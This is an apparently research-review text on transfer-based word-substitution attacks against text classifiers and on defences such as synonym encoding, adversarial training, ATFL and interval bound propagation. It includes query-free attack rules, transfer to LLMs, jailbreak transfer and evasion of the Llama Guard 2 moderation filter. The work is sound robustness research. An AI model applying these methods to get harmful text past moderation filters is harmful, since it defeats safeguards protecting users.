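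Statisticians call the chance that a test detects a real effect its power, and usually aim for at least 80%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes a survey in which 65% of the population prefers one of two dialogue systems. The survey detects this preference more than 80% of the time with a sample of 100 people, but only about 30% of the time with 25. When an underpowered test does find a significant difference, it also tends to overestimate the size of that difference. A weak transfer attack makes the effect being measured smaller, so detecting it takes a larger sample.

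### What 200 texts can show

If a model's true accuracy is p and researchers test it on n randomly chosen texts, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

For a model that scores 87% on 200 texts, the standard error is 2.4 points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, about 4.7 points either way, so the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 92%. The margin would be 2.1 points with 1,000 texts and 0.8 with the full AG News test set of 7,600. These margins cover only the variation from choosing texts at random. Retraining the same network from another random start could also change the score.

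Two models whose margins of error overlap may still differ reliably if they were tested on the same texts, because a difficult sample lowers both scores. A paired comparison accounts for this by using only the texts on which the models' results differ. It suits transfer tests because every target receives the same altered texts, whereas in a direct attack each model receives texts altered specifically to fool it.

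The standard method, which Card and colleagues recommend, is McNemar's test. Let b be the number of texts that only the first model labels correctly, and c the number that only the second does. The test computes

(b − c)² / (b + c).

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, meaning that equally accurate models would produce a value that large less than 5% of the time. The LSTM's 40-text drop gives a value well above this threshold. Even if the altered wording had corrected all 19 of the LSTM's earlier errors and caused 59 new ones, the value would be 40² / 78, or 20.5.

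Small gaps may be due to chance. On one set of texts crafted on the CNN, BERT with synonym encoding classified four fewer texts correctly than BERT without it. If the two versions disagreed on 20 texts, split 12 to 8, the test statistic would be 0.8. If they disagreed on just those four, it would be 4.0, slightly over the threshold, but the formula is unreliable for such small counts. An exact calculation treats each disagreement as a coin toss, and four tosses all land the same way 12.5% of the time. That probability first falls below 5% with six tosses, when it is 3.1%. On 200 texts, no gap under 3 points can therefore be significant, however closely the models otherwise agree. In some of the tests above, blocking every transferred text would have prevented fewer than six of BERT's errors, so those tests could not have shown that even a perfect defence worked.

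Readers cannot run the paired test on these experiments because the published tables give only each model's total, not b and c. A paper could fix this by reporting those two numbers for each comparison or by releasing the individual predictions.

Researchers can also work out beforehand how many texts they need. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula for two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ on the same test items. For 80% power at the 5% level, it is

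n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

σ² = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here ρ is the correlation between the models' successes. It is 0 if their successes are unrelated, and higher the more their correct answers coincide. With an assumed correlation of 0.5, researchers would need about 2,100 texts to separate 87% from 89% if they tested both models on the same texts, or about 4,100 per model if they used separate samples. The formula also gives the smallest gap that a given number of texts can reliably detect, which is about 6.4 points for 200 texts at the same correlation.

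Larger tests also have this limit. Kotawala examined the ten best language models on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, and four of the nine score differences between models ranked next to each other were too small to detect with 80% power.

Repeating the comparison under several attacks adds less evidence than it seems to when the attacks are all run on the same sample. If a defence wins under GSA, PWWS and GA on the same 200 news items, an unrepresentative sample could bias all three results in the same direction.

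### Choices that a report must state

*Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) notes that text classification had no established protocol for measuring robustness at the time. Readers therefore depend on each paper to describe its own protocol.

The table, taken from the synonym-encoding paper, shows the accuracy of undefended models on AG News after PWWS attacks. Each row is a surrogate model and each column is a target model.

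| Surrogate | CNN | LSTM | Bi-LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 37.5 (direct) | 70.5 | 70.0 | 90.5 |
| LSTM | 83.0 | 30.0 (direct) | 67.5 | 93.0 |
| Bi-LSTM | 80.0 | 67.5 | 29.0 (direct) | 92.5 |
| BERT | 81.0 | 82.5 | 83.0 | 68.0 (direct) |

The average over the 12 transfer results is 80.1%. Without BERT it is 73.1%, and with the four direct attacks included it is 70.3%. These averages differ even though the models are the same, so an average means little unless the reader knows which pairs went into it. Yuan and colleagues used a far larger grid, with 63 models and 500 successful adversarial examples from each, but each published figure for a pair of architectures is also an average over many versions.

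Image researchers have found that testing transfer on a narrow range of models can give misleading results. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) retested 12 attacks that earlier work had tried mainly on convolutional networks. Across 18 models of four types, the attacks transferred less well than reported, and their ranking changed. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) also criticised the use of too few surrogates and targets, and built a benchmark with 25 models. The LSTM and Bi-LSTM in the grid above are closely related, so the grid contains fewer independent tests than its size suggests.

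Evaluators must also report whether the surrogate had a defence. A defended model may withstand texts crafted against an undefended surrogate simply because it is vulnerable to different texts, as *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) warns.

Robustness to transferred attacks can be reported as the average over all surrogates or as the result for the worst one. The LSTM averages 73.5% over its three transfer results, but scores 67.5% on adversarial texts from the Bi-LSTM. The worst result is the better guide for a defender. A stricter rule counts the attack on a text as successful if the adversarial version from any surrogate fools the target, which gives the attacker three attempts per text instead of one.

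**Tries per text.** In *SEP-Attack*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) craft ten candidates for each text without querying the target model and count a success if any of them fools it. Their success rate against BERT on AG News is 58.8%. From that figure alone, the average success rate of a single candidate could be anywhere from 5.9%, if only one in ten worked on each fooled text, to 58.8%, if all ten did. Ten tries may be realistic for a spammer with many accounts but not for someone who is banned after one failure. Liu and colleagues also plot success rate against the number of tries, so readers can find the rate for the number their own system allows.

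Attackers have more ways to succeed when the limit on changed words is higher. Wang and colleagues set the limit at 25% of the words for FGPM, the gradient-based attack they introduce in the ATFL paper, and Yuan and colleagues allow 30% in one of their experiments. For an AG News item of 43 words, these limits allow 10 and 12 changes. Other papers cap the number of words instead, and *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* sets the cap for one attack at 20. That is nearly half of a typical news item but only 9% of a film review of 215 words, so the same cap is stricter on datasets with longer texts. A paper should report how many words the attack changed as well as the limit. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020) does so with a "substitution rate", the number of replaced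 words divided by the length of the text.

An evaluation should also report the attack's stopping rule, because an attack that keeps changing the text after the surrogate model misclassifies it may transfer better but make more changes.

### Pitfalls from image research, and which apply to text

Xiaosen Wang, who led the work on both word-level defences, has since reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks on image classifiers. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) run the attacks under common settings and list practices that make comparisons unfair.

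They first warn against comparing attacks of different kinds as if they were alternatives. One attack may improve the search and another may add surrogates, and an attacker can combine the two. Text attacks can be combined in the same way, because the search method, the synonym set and the choice of surrogates are separate parts. If PWWS with WordNet synonyms beats GA with embedding neighbours, the synonyms may be the reason. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in the synonym-encoding paper by giving every attack the same kind of synonym list.

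Models with the same name can have different weights. The review notes that newer published versions of ResNet, a standard image network, are more robust than older ones, and recommends testing on the newer ones. Text classifiers differ at least as much. On the short film reviews of the MR dataset, BERT scored 86.0% in the TextFooler experiments and 96.7% in those of Liu and colleagues, so it is unsafe to compare attack results on "BERT" between the two papers.

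The review also warns that some attacks gain their advantage by doing much more computation. In the ATFL paper, an improved genetic algorithm called IGA took 965 seconds to craft 200 texts on the CNN, while FGPM took 8 seconds. IGA's texts still did not transfer better, since the LSTM's accuracy was 74.5% on them and 72.5% on FGPM's.

Wang and colleagues say they tested only 200 texts because the older attacks were slow. Speed matters less in transfer tests, because researchers craft the texts once per surrogate and can reuse them on every target. PWWS took 122 seconds for 200 texts on the CNN. At that rate, the full test set would have taken about 77 minutes, and the margin of error would have fallen from 4.7 points to 0.8. On the LSTM, the full set would have taken 12 days with PWWS but less than 20 minutes with FGPM.

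The target should receive each adversarial example as text, in the form a person would submit, and tokenize it itself. The review warns that some image researchers test adversarial examples as exact decimal values, which change when the image is saved as an ordinary file. This warning hardly applies to text, which needs no rounding, but the nearest equivalent is passing the target the surrogate's token IDs instead of the finished text.

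Success rates can also be inflated by errors that the target would have made without an attack. The review by Wang, Ge and colleagues includes these errors because it divides the target's errors by all the attacked images. Nine of its gradient-based attacks had success rates between 36.5% and 67.3% on an undefended network, but all nine had rates between 39.7% and 40.8% on an adversarially trained one. This narrow range suggests that the defended model would have made most of those errors without any attack. Evaluations of text classifiers can avoid this problem by reporting clean accuracy on the same sample or by using the attack success rate as defined above.

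Wang, Zheng and colleagues add that a large enough change can lower any model's accuracy without exploiting a weakness that the models share. To reduce this problem, they limit the change to each pixel to a quarter of the usual amount. They also run targeted attacks, which succeed only if the model gives one particular wrong label. A targeted attack would be a useful extra check on AG News, which has four labels, but would add nothing on film reviews with two labels, because there is only one wrong label to give.

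A high limit on replaced words is the text equivalent of a large pixel change, and a simple control is to replace the same number of words at random. In the synonym-encoding paper, Wang and colleagues replaced 10% of the words in AG News items with arbitrary dictionary words, and an undefended CNN lost only 2.4 points. They ran this check for a different purpose and on the CNN rather than the LSTM. Still, the result suggests that clumsy wording accounts for only a small part of the LSTM's 20-point drop, unless PWWS changed far more than 10% of the words.

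## What decides whether an adversarial text fools a second model?

In the grid of PWWS results above, texts crafted on the LSTM lowered the Bi-LSTM's accuracy to 67.5% but left BERT's at 93.0%. The Bi-LSTM is closely related to the LSTM, while BERT differs from it in architecture, tokenisation and pre-training. Four models are too few to show which of these differences protected BERT, so Yuan and colleagues compared 63 models.

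### Varying one factor at a time

Sixty of the 63 models are LSTMs, Bi-LSTMs and CNNs with between one and six layers. Some take words as input, some take characters, and some take both. The word-based models start from either random embeddings or public pre-trained ones (GloVe, word2vec or fastText). The models that take both use ELMo, a pre-trained network that represents each word based on its letters and the sentence around it. The other three are BERT and two of its variants, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

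Yuan and colleagues tested two attacks, PWWS and GA, on two datasets, AG News and MR. Both attacks used WordNet synonyms. They attacked each model using 1,000 test texts, drew 500 of the altered texts that had fooled it, and ran those through the other models.

The study isolated each factor by comparing models that differed only in that factor. For example, one target was a two-layer, word-based LSTM with random embeddings. To measure the effect of architecture, the study crafted adversarial texts on a Bi-LSTM and a CNN with the same depth, input and embeddings as the target. To measure the effect of embeddings, it used two-layer LSTMs that started from GloVe, word2vec or fastText. It compared each transfer rate with the target's base transfer rate, which is the rate between two copies of the same model.

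The table shows how many percentage points the transfer rate fell below the base rate, on average, when only one factor differed.

| Factor that differs | AG News, PWWS | AG News, GA | MR, PWWS | MR, GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Embeddings | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Capacity (number of layers) | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

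The factors rank in the same order in all four columns, but their effects are much larger with PWWS than with GA. A different tokenisation lowers the attacker's score by almost 29 points with PWWS and by at most five with GA. With GA on AG News, the effects of embeddings and capacity differ by only 0.2 points. Yuan and colleagues do not explain why GA is so much less sensitive to the choice of surrogate.

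The one-factor comparison of tokenisation also covers only words and characters, because the only sub-word models, BERT and its relatives, differ from the others in architecture and pre-training too. It therefore doesn't measure how well texts transfer between two models with different sub-word vocabularies, which is the usual situation today.

One example from Yuan and colleagues suggests how tokenisation can limit transfer. They tried eight replacements for "Storage" in a news item that begins "Storage, servers bruise HP earnings", and recorded how far each one lowered the log probability of the correct label. In each word-based model, five of the eight, including "entrepot" and "storehouse", had identical effects. In one model, each lowered the log probability by 4.14. These rare words were probably missing from the models' vocabulary, so each became the same "unknown" symbol and the swap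 amounted to deleting "Storage". The character-based models still processed the letters, and the same five words had different effects on them. A rare synonym can therefore fool a word-based surrogate for a reason that does not apply to a target model that uses smaller units.

### Transfer is not symmetric

The table below shows the transfer rates (%) for PWWS on AG News, averaged over all models of each type. Rows are surrogates and columns are targets.

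| Surrogate | LSTM | Bi-LSTM | CNN | BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8 | 39.4 | 35.3 | 19.0 |
| Bi-LSTM | 38.7 | 42.0 | 33.7 | 18.3 |
| CNN | 34.3 | 33.4 | 44.2 | 16.9 |
| BERT family | 35.7 | 34.6 | 34.8 | 39.6 |

Texts crafted on LSTMs fooled BERT-family models 19.0% of the time, while texts crafted on BERT-family models fooled LSTMs 35.7% of the time. Texts crafted on one BERT-family model fooled others in the family 39.6% of the time, about twice as often as the LSTM texts did, so the 19.0% figure doesn't mean that these models are robust in general.

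Yuan and colleagues suggest that transfer depends on which words each model relies on. LSTMs and CNNs often depend on a few keywords, while the BERT models use more of the text. Replacing an LSTM's keywords therefore leaves BERT with plenty of other evidence, but an attacker who has changed enough to fool BERT has probably replaced the LSTM's keywords too. This is plausible, although they print a word-by-word comparison only for the "Storage" item. They also cite earlier research with a similar finding.

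Part of the asymmetry may come from the transfer rate, which counts only texts that fooled the surrogate. BERT is harder to fool, so the texts that fool it may be the easiest to attack on any model. In a separate run with a limit of 30% on replaced words, PWWS fooled BERT on 33.2% of the AG News items and an LSTM on 64.1%. Multiplying these by the transfer rates gives 33.2% × 35.7% = 11.9% from BERT to the LSTM and 64.1% × 19.0% = 12.2% in the other direction. On this estimate, an attacker who starts with the same texts gets about 12% of them past the second model either way. The estimate is rough because the transfer experiment must have allowed more changes than the separate run. It drew 500 successes from 1,000 texts, which requires a success rate of at least 50%.

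### The same accidents in the same data

Adversarial texts can transfer even between networks that weren't designed to resemble each other. Yuan and colleagues explain this by the models having learned from the same data. If a word appears mostly in positive reviews, every model trained on those reviews can learn to treat it as a positive sign, even if its meaning isn't positive. Replacing it with a synonym that appears mostly in negative reviews should then mislead them all.

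They tested this idea by distilling attacks into fixed rules of the form "in a text with this label, replace this word with that one". They first chose an ensemble, a group of models whose scores are averaged, using a genetic search for the group of a given size whose adversarial texts transferred best to the rest of the pool. For the PWWS attack on AG News, the best group of six had two ELMo models, three word-based networks with different architectures and embeddings, and RoBERTa. Using more than six models brought little further gain.

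With a six-model ensemble, they went through the training texts and tried every allowed replacement of every word. Let g(x; z) be the ensemble's raw score for label z on text x, let y be the correct label, and let x̂ be the text with one word replaced. Each trial contributes

[g(x; y) − g(x̂; y)] + the sum, over every other label z, of [g(x̂; z) − g(x; z)].

The first part is the drop in the correct label's score, and the second is the rise in the wrong labels' scores. A rule's priority is the average over all trials of the same swap under the same label. To attack a new text, the attacker applies the matching rules in order of priority until they reach the limit on replaced words. The attacker never has to query the target, but does need the text's true label, which they know if they wrote the text.

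One rule for positive film reviews replaces "average" with "mediocre". Yuan and colleagues checked it against pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(w, z) = log [p(w, z) / (p(w) × p(z))].

| | Link with "positive" | Link with "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| "average" | 5.741 | 5.004 |
| "mediocre" | 2.086 | 6.408 |
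| Change | −3.655 | +1.404 |

The swap weakens the link with the correct label by 3.655 and strengthens the link with the wrong label, "negative", by 1.404, a total shift of 5.059. Only the direction and relative size of these numbers are meaningful, because the formula cannot produce values this large for two equally common labels and the paper does not state what scale it used.

"Mediocre" is also a harsher word than "average", so this link is not entirely an accident. Rules that swap words unrelated to a film's quality are better evidence. One replaces "web" with "network" in positive reviews, because "web" occurs with positive reviews in the training data and "network" with negative ones.

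### Attacking without queries

The rules worked about as well as PWWS did with its queries. The table gives attack success rates (%) on AG News with up to 30% of the words replaced.

| Attack | Queries per text, on average | All 63 models | LSTM | CNN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from the ensemble | 0 | 69.0 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 33.0 |
| Rules from mutual information alone | 0 | 39.6 | 45.1 | 39.7 | 19.7 |
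| PWWS | 176 | 69.1 | 64.1 | 76.1 | 33.2 |
| GA | 381 | 82.4 | 80.7 | 88.7 | 65.5 |

The second row is the best evidence for the shared-data explanation. Its rules come from counting words in the training set, without any neural network, and they still fooled the models on 39.6% of AG News items and 79.0% of MR film reviews. But the ensemble's rules fooled the models much more often on AG News, so the networks must share weaknesses that simple word counts miss.

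The comparison with PWWS slightly favours the rules, because PWWS is a weak attack on BERT, which GA fooled nearly twice as often. On MR, the rules fooled BERT on 58.3% of reviews, while PWWS fooled it on 78.5%. The rules also benefited from the targets' own training data, and the 63 targets include the kinds of model used in the ensemble. To address this overlap in model types, Yuan and colleagues repeated the procedure on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and tested the rules on three models outside the pool. The rules succeeded on 68.4% to 73.8% of texts, against 67.7% to 75.8% for TextFooler, which used about 24 queries per text.

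A limit of 30% also allows some odd wording. In one news item that fooled all 63 models, the rules changed "Nortel Networks Corp." to "Nortel Web Corp." A reader would still classify the item as business news but would notice something was wrong.

### Shared pre-training

The one-factor comparison ranks embeddings third, well behind architecture. Li, Liu and colleagues reached what they call the opposite conclusion in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*. A universal adversarial text is a short string that an attacker can put in front of any input to push the classifier towards a chosen wrong label. The team crafted three-word strings on LSTMs and tested them on LSTMs, CNNs and self-attention networks (a simple relative of BERT's design), each with fastText, GloVe or BERT embeddings. Their transfer scores are rates normalised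 against a direct attack on the same target.

On Yelp, a dataset of customer reviews, strings from the fastText LSTM scored 0.80 on the fastText CNN and 0.42 on the fastText self-attention network, but 0 and 0.05 on the same two networks with GloVe. Strings from the LSTM with BERT embeddings scored 0.67 and 0.70 on the other BERT-based networks and at most 0.37 on all others. The pattern was less clear on SST-2, a set of short film reviews. Strings transferred well between fastText and GloVe models, with scores from 0.70 to 1.00, but rarely from either of them to BERT-based models, where the highest score was 0.12.

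The two studies are easier to reconcile than Li and colleagues suggest. Li and colleagues froze the embeddings during training, so every model with GloVe kept the same word representations. Yuan and colleagues started with pre-trained word embeddings, which training can then change. The attacks also differ, since one inserts three unrelated words and the other swaps synonyms.

Yuan and colleagues' own results also suggest that shared pre-training matters when the pre-trained part does more of the processing. GloVe supplies only a list of word vectors, while ELMo processes the whole sentence before passing its output to the classifier. Texts crafted on GloVe models fooled other GloVe models 50.3% of the time and models with random embeddings 48.1% of the time, so sharing GloVe made almost no difference. Texts crafted on ELMo models fooled other ELMo models 67.9% of the time, the highest rate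 for any pair of input types, but fooled models with any other input type at most 40.8% of the time.

Only some kinds of pre-training also make targets more robust to transfer, although pre-training in general is said to do so. Averaged over all surrogates, the transfer rate was 21.0% for the BERT family and 41.5% for models with random embeddings. The rates for word2vec and fastText models were almost the same as for random embeddings, at 41.3% and 41.2%.

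An experiment on BERT also shows that a surrogate from the target's own family is the greater threat. In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) queried each target with news articles, trained a standard-sized BERT to copy its answers, and used that copy as the surrogate. On AG News, the crafted texts fooled a standard-sized BERT 47.5% of the time and a larger BERT 42.7% of the time. The rates were 36.4% for standard-sized RoBERTa and 27.7% for large RoBERTa. The attack used misspellings rather than synonyms, and RoBERTa differs from BERT in both its sub-word vocabulary and its pre-training, so the experiment cannot show which difference reduced transfer.

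### Do these findings hold for newer language models?

There is little evidence about what decides whether an adversarial text fools a second model. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated, on current language models, the earlier comparisons that varied one factor at a time, and Liu and colleagues still described transfer attacks on text as "underexplored" in 2026. The newer experiments change several factors at once and use models that are now well behind the state of the art.

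Liu and colleagues ran the closest thing to a follow-up, a retest that served as a baseline for their own ensemble attack. They applied similar replacement rules with a limit of 0.15, which appears to mean 15% of the words, and allowed ten tries per text. On AG News, the success rates fell to 22.4% for BERT, 23.5% for an LSTM and 22.2% for a CNN. BERT no longer had an advantage over the other two, so the generous limit in the original test may explain much of the original gap.

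The same rules succeeded on 18.8% of items with Llama-3-8B, 20.4% with Mistral-7B and 15.6% with GPT-3.5. These models labelled only 75% to 82% of the unaltered items correctly, which suggests that they were following instructions and had not been trained on AG News. If so, shared training labels cannot fully explain the transfer. But a model that is unsure about many items may change its answer after any rewording, especially when the attacker has ten tries. The experiment had no control with random replacements to test for this.

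Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, tested Llama Guard 2, a language model with 8 billion parameters that labels text as safe or unsafe. They crafted word substitutions on BERT and RoBERTa, using a dataset of machine-written hate speech and harmless statements. The resulting texts transferred to Llama Guard 2 at rates of 14.6% and 8.3%, respectively, while a direct attack on it succeeded 80.45% of the time. They call the transfer negligible, but the rates were 42.2% and 30.8% among the toxic texts, which are the ones an attacker wants to get past a moderation filter. BERT and RoBERTa differ from Llama Guard 2 in tokeniser, architecture, size and labelling scheme, so the result can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

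Some of the newer evidence is very limited. Chiramal and Soh (2025), in *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI*, compared four models on twelve variants of one short text about bankruptcy. Eleven variants fooled BERT, one fooled RoBERTa and none fooled DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks meant to elicit harmful answers from chat models transferred better within a model family when the two models had more similar internal representations (a rank correlation of 0.91). Between models from different families, greater similarity was associated with worse transfer (−0.34).

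### Choosing a surrogate for a test

The choice of surrogate can make a transfer test easy or hard to pass, even without a defence. A word-based target is easy to test with a character-based surrogate. In PWWS attacks on AG News, texts from the character-based surrogate fooled word-based models only 23% to 26% of the time, while texts from other word-based models fooled them 39% to 49% of the time. Any word-based surrogate makes an easy test for BERT, with texts fooling it about 17% of the time. A hard test for BERT uses a surrogate that starts from the same public pre-trained parameters. This test is also realistic, because an attacker can download those parameters as easily as the defender can.

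Testers gain less from adding deeper or shallower versions of the same network, because capacity had the smallest effect. Yuan and colleagues recommend at least one model for each type of tokenisation and only a few different depths. The surrogate mattered little under GA, so it would be unwise to assume that a pair of models that resists PWWS will resist every other attack.

By this standard, Wang and colleagues' transfer tests of BERT in the synonym-encoding paper were easy, because all three surrogates were word-based. PWWS fooled the LSTM on about 121 of the 200 news items, and undefended BERT made only 14 mistakes on the resulting texts. Even if all 14 came from the 121, the transfer rate would be just 12%, lower than the 19.0% that Yuan and colleagues measured with WordNet synonyms. The hardest transfer tests in Wang and colleagues' grid are between the LSTM and the Bi-LSTM, and those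 results are the most informative about a defence.

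## How do word-level defences fare when the attacker's model is different?

In the synonym-encoding paper, Wang and colleagues test three defences on transferred texts: their own synonym encoding method (SEM), retraining on adversarial examples, and a certified defence called interval bound propagation (IBP). In the ATFL paper, Wang and colleagues add ATFL as a fourth.

All four defences are meant to keep a classifier's answer the same when someone swaps a word for a near-synonym. SEM rewrites the text before it reaches the classifier. Retraining and ATFL change the classifier's training data, and IBP trains the network against a calculated worst case.

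### SEM: one code for each group of synonyms

SEM puts an encoder in front of the classifier. The encoder is a fixed lookup table that replaces each word with a code, which is itself an ordinary word. Wang and colleagues build the table once, from the synonym sets described earlier (up to ten neighbours within a distance of 0.5). The algorithm has four steps:

1. Sort the vocabulary from the most frequent word to the least frequent.
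2. Take the next word that has no code. If any of its synonyms has a code already, give the word the code of the closest one. Otherwise, make the word its own code.
3. Give the same code to each of that word's synonyms that still lacks one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every word has a code.

The table below works through a small vocabulary with invented neighbours.

| Word reached | Closest synonym with a code | Code | Synonyms that receive the same code |
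|---|---|---|---|
| company | none | company | firm, corporation |
| profit | none | profit | earnings |
| big | none | big | large |
| reports | none | reports | none |
| sizeable | large (coded as "big") | big | hefty |

The encoder turns "Firm reports hefty earnings" into "company reports big profit". Rewriting the headline as "Corporation reports large profit" doesn't help an attacker, because the encoder produces the same four words. Wang and colleagues train the classifier on encoded texts and keep the encoder in place when the classifier is in use. The defence requires no changes to the network and no adversarial examples for training.

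Codes can spread through chains of synonyms to words that are not synonyms of each other. "Hefty" received the code "big" through "sizeable" and "large", and it might be much further than 0.5 from "big". SEM can also separate related words when one of them has several senses. *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Wang and He, 2022) gives the example of "substantial", which belongs to two different sets of related words. SEM can give it only one code, so it loses its link with one of the sets. If an attacker replaces "substantial" with a word from that set, the classifier's input changes.

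The order of the words matters too. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the vocabulary before building the table, SEM was much less robust to direct attacks on IMDB reviews, though still better than retraining. Ordering only the 5,000 most frequent words was enough to restore good results on the CNN and the LSTMs. They chose the distance limit by trying values from 0 to 1.2. Accuracy under attack peaked at 0.5 and fell at higher limits, because larger groups included words with different meanings.

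### Retraining on adversarial texts

For the second defence, Wang and colleagues train a normal classifier and run PWWS to produce adversarial texts equal to 10% of the training set (12,000 texts for AG News). They add these texts, with their correct labels, to the original training data and train again. They call this adversarial training, but calling it "augmentation" distinguishes it from ATFL. They chose PWWS because it is faster than GA and more effective than GSA.

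The added texts exploit the weaknesses of a model that has already finished training. Retraining produces a different network, whose weaknesses the added texts may not cover. Wang and colleagues argue in the ATFL paper that adversarial training needs plenty of examples crafted on the current version of the model. PWWS is too slow to supply them. At the speed the researchers measured on an LSTM, it would take almost 20 days to process even 12,000 texts.

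This weakness matters less against transfer attacks, because an attacker who uses an undefended surrogate produces texts much like those the augmented model trained on. PubDef relies on the same idea for images.

### ATFL: new adversarial examples at every step

ATFL solves the speed problem with a faster attack, FGPM. Instead of querying the model with every candidate synonym, FGPM estimates each candidate's effect from the gradient. Let w be a word's vector, ŵ the vector of a possible replacement, and g the gradient of the training loss at w. The estimated rise in the loss is

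(ŵ − w) · g.

Suppose vectors had only two coordinates, "profit" was at (1.0, 0.5) and the gradient was (0.4, −0.2). A synonym at (1.3, 0.4) would score 0.3 × 0.4 + (−0.1) × (−0.2) = 0.14. Another at (1.1, 0.8) would score 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.3 × (−0.2) = −0.02, so by FGPM's estimate it would help the classifier slightly. In each round, FGPM finds the highest-scoring synonym for every word, makes the single replacement with the highest score, and recalculates the gradient. It stops when the label flips or it reaches the limit on rounds.

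The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly between the two words, which is only roughly true. But each round needs only one gradient calculation, however many synonyms there are. At its measured speed on the LSTM, FGPM could attack all 120,000 AG News training items in about five hours.

During training, ATFL creates an adversarial version x′ of each text x using the model's current parameters. It then minimises

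αJ(x, y) + (1 − α)J(x′, y) + λ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖,

where J is the ordinary training loss, y is the correct label, and F gives the model's raw scores for all the labels. Wang and colleagues set both α and λ to 0.5. The first two terms reward correct answers on the original and the altered text. The third, known as logit pairing, penalises any difference between the raw scores on the two texts, even if both answers are correct.

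For a news item whose correct label is the first of four, raw scores of (3, 1, 0, 0) for the original and (2, 2, 0, 0) for the altered text give ordinary losses of 0.21 and 0.82. The straight-line distance between the two sets of scores is 1.41. The total loss is 0.5 × 0.21 + 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 1.41 = 1.22, and more than half of it comes from the pairing term, 0.5 × 1.41.

The pairing term helps, at least under direct attack. Removing it lowered the CNN's accuracy under PWWS from 88.0% to 77.0% and the LSTM's from 88.0% to 84.0%. But when Wang and colleagues kept the pairing term and dropped the loss on altered texts, the CNN scored 33.5%, slightly worse than with no defence. They did not test these variants on transferred texts.

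### Interval bound propagation: a proof for a whole synonym set

The other three defences make successful attacks rarer but don't rule them out. IBP can prove that no combination of listed synonyms changes the label of a given text. Checking the combinations one by one is infeasible, because a typical IMDB review has about 10³¹ of them, according to *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019).

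IBP instead tracks the range of values each quantity in the network could take. For each word, it finds the smallest and largest value of every coordinate among the vectors of the word and its synonyms. These limits form a box that contains all those vectors. IBP then calculates the lowest and highest values the next layer could produce from any points in the boxes, and continues layer by layer to the output. If the correct label still has the highest score in the worst case, the text has a certificate.

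Suppose a word has one synonym and their vectors are (0.6, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.1). The box runs from 0.3 to 0.6 in the first coordinate and from 0.1 to 0.5 in the second. If the classifier's score is twice the first coordinate minus the second, the two words score 0.7 and 0.5, and the lowest score in the box is 2 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1. If any score above 0 means "positive", the label is certain. If the threshold were 0.2, the proof would fail even though both words score above it, because the lowest score comes from a point in the box that matches no real word.

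These gaps grow as they pass through more layers, so a normally trained network earns few certificates. Jia and colleagues therefore train the network to minimise

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the worst-case loss.

Training starts with tiny boxes and κ at zero, then gradually increases the box size and κ. The word vectors also pass through an extra learned layer before the boxes are drawn, so training can arrange synonyms to fit inside smaller boxes.

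An IBP certificate holds against transfer attacks as well as direct ones. If the classifier labels a text correctly and IBP certifies it, no substitutions from the synonym list can make the classifier mislabel it, whichever surrogate the attacker used. The certificate does not cover substitutions outside the list, and many texts may have no certificate.

IBP also works badly on some networks. Wang and colleagues report that it hardly converged on the LSTM and the Bi-LSTM. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) could give no IBP result for BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with a network's depth and become too wide to prove anything.

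### Results on AG News

The table shows each target's accuracy (%), with and without a defence, on texts crafted with PWWS against undefended surrogates. A dash marks a combination that Wang and colleagues did not test.

| Surrogate | Target | No defence | Augmentation | IBP | SEM | ATFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | LSTM | 70.5 | 87.5 | 83.0 | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| CNN | Bi-LSTM | 70.0 | 87.0 | 86.5 | 90.5 | 90.0 |
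| CNN | BERT | 90.5 | 95.0 | – | 90.5 | – |
| LSTM | CNN | 83.0 | 89.0 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| LSTM | Bi-LSTM | 67.5 | 85.5 | 86.5 | 90.5 | 90.0 |
| LSTM | BERT | 93.0 | 95.0 | – | 90.5 | – |
| Bi-LSTM | CNN | 80.0 | 87.0 | 87.0 | 86.5 | 89.0 |
| Bi-LSTM | LSTM | 67.5 | 87.5 | 83.5 | 90.5 | 91.5 |
| Bi-LSTM | BERT | 92.5 | 95.5 | – | 90.5 | – |
| BERT | CNN | 81.0 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 87.0 | – |
| BERT | LSTM | 82.5 | 88.0 | 84.0 | 91.5 | – |
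| BERT | Bi-LSTM | 83.0 | 88.0 | 87.5 | 91.5 | – |

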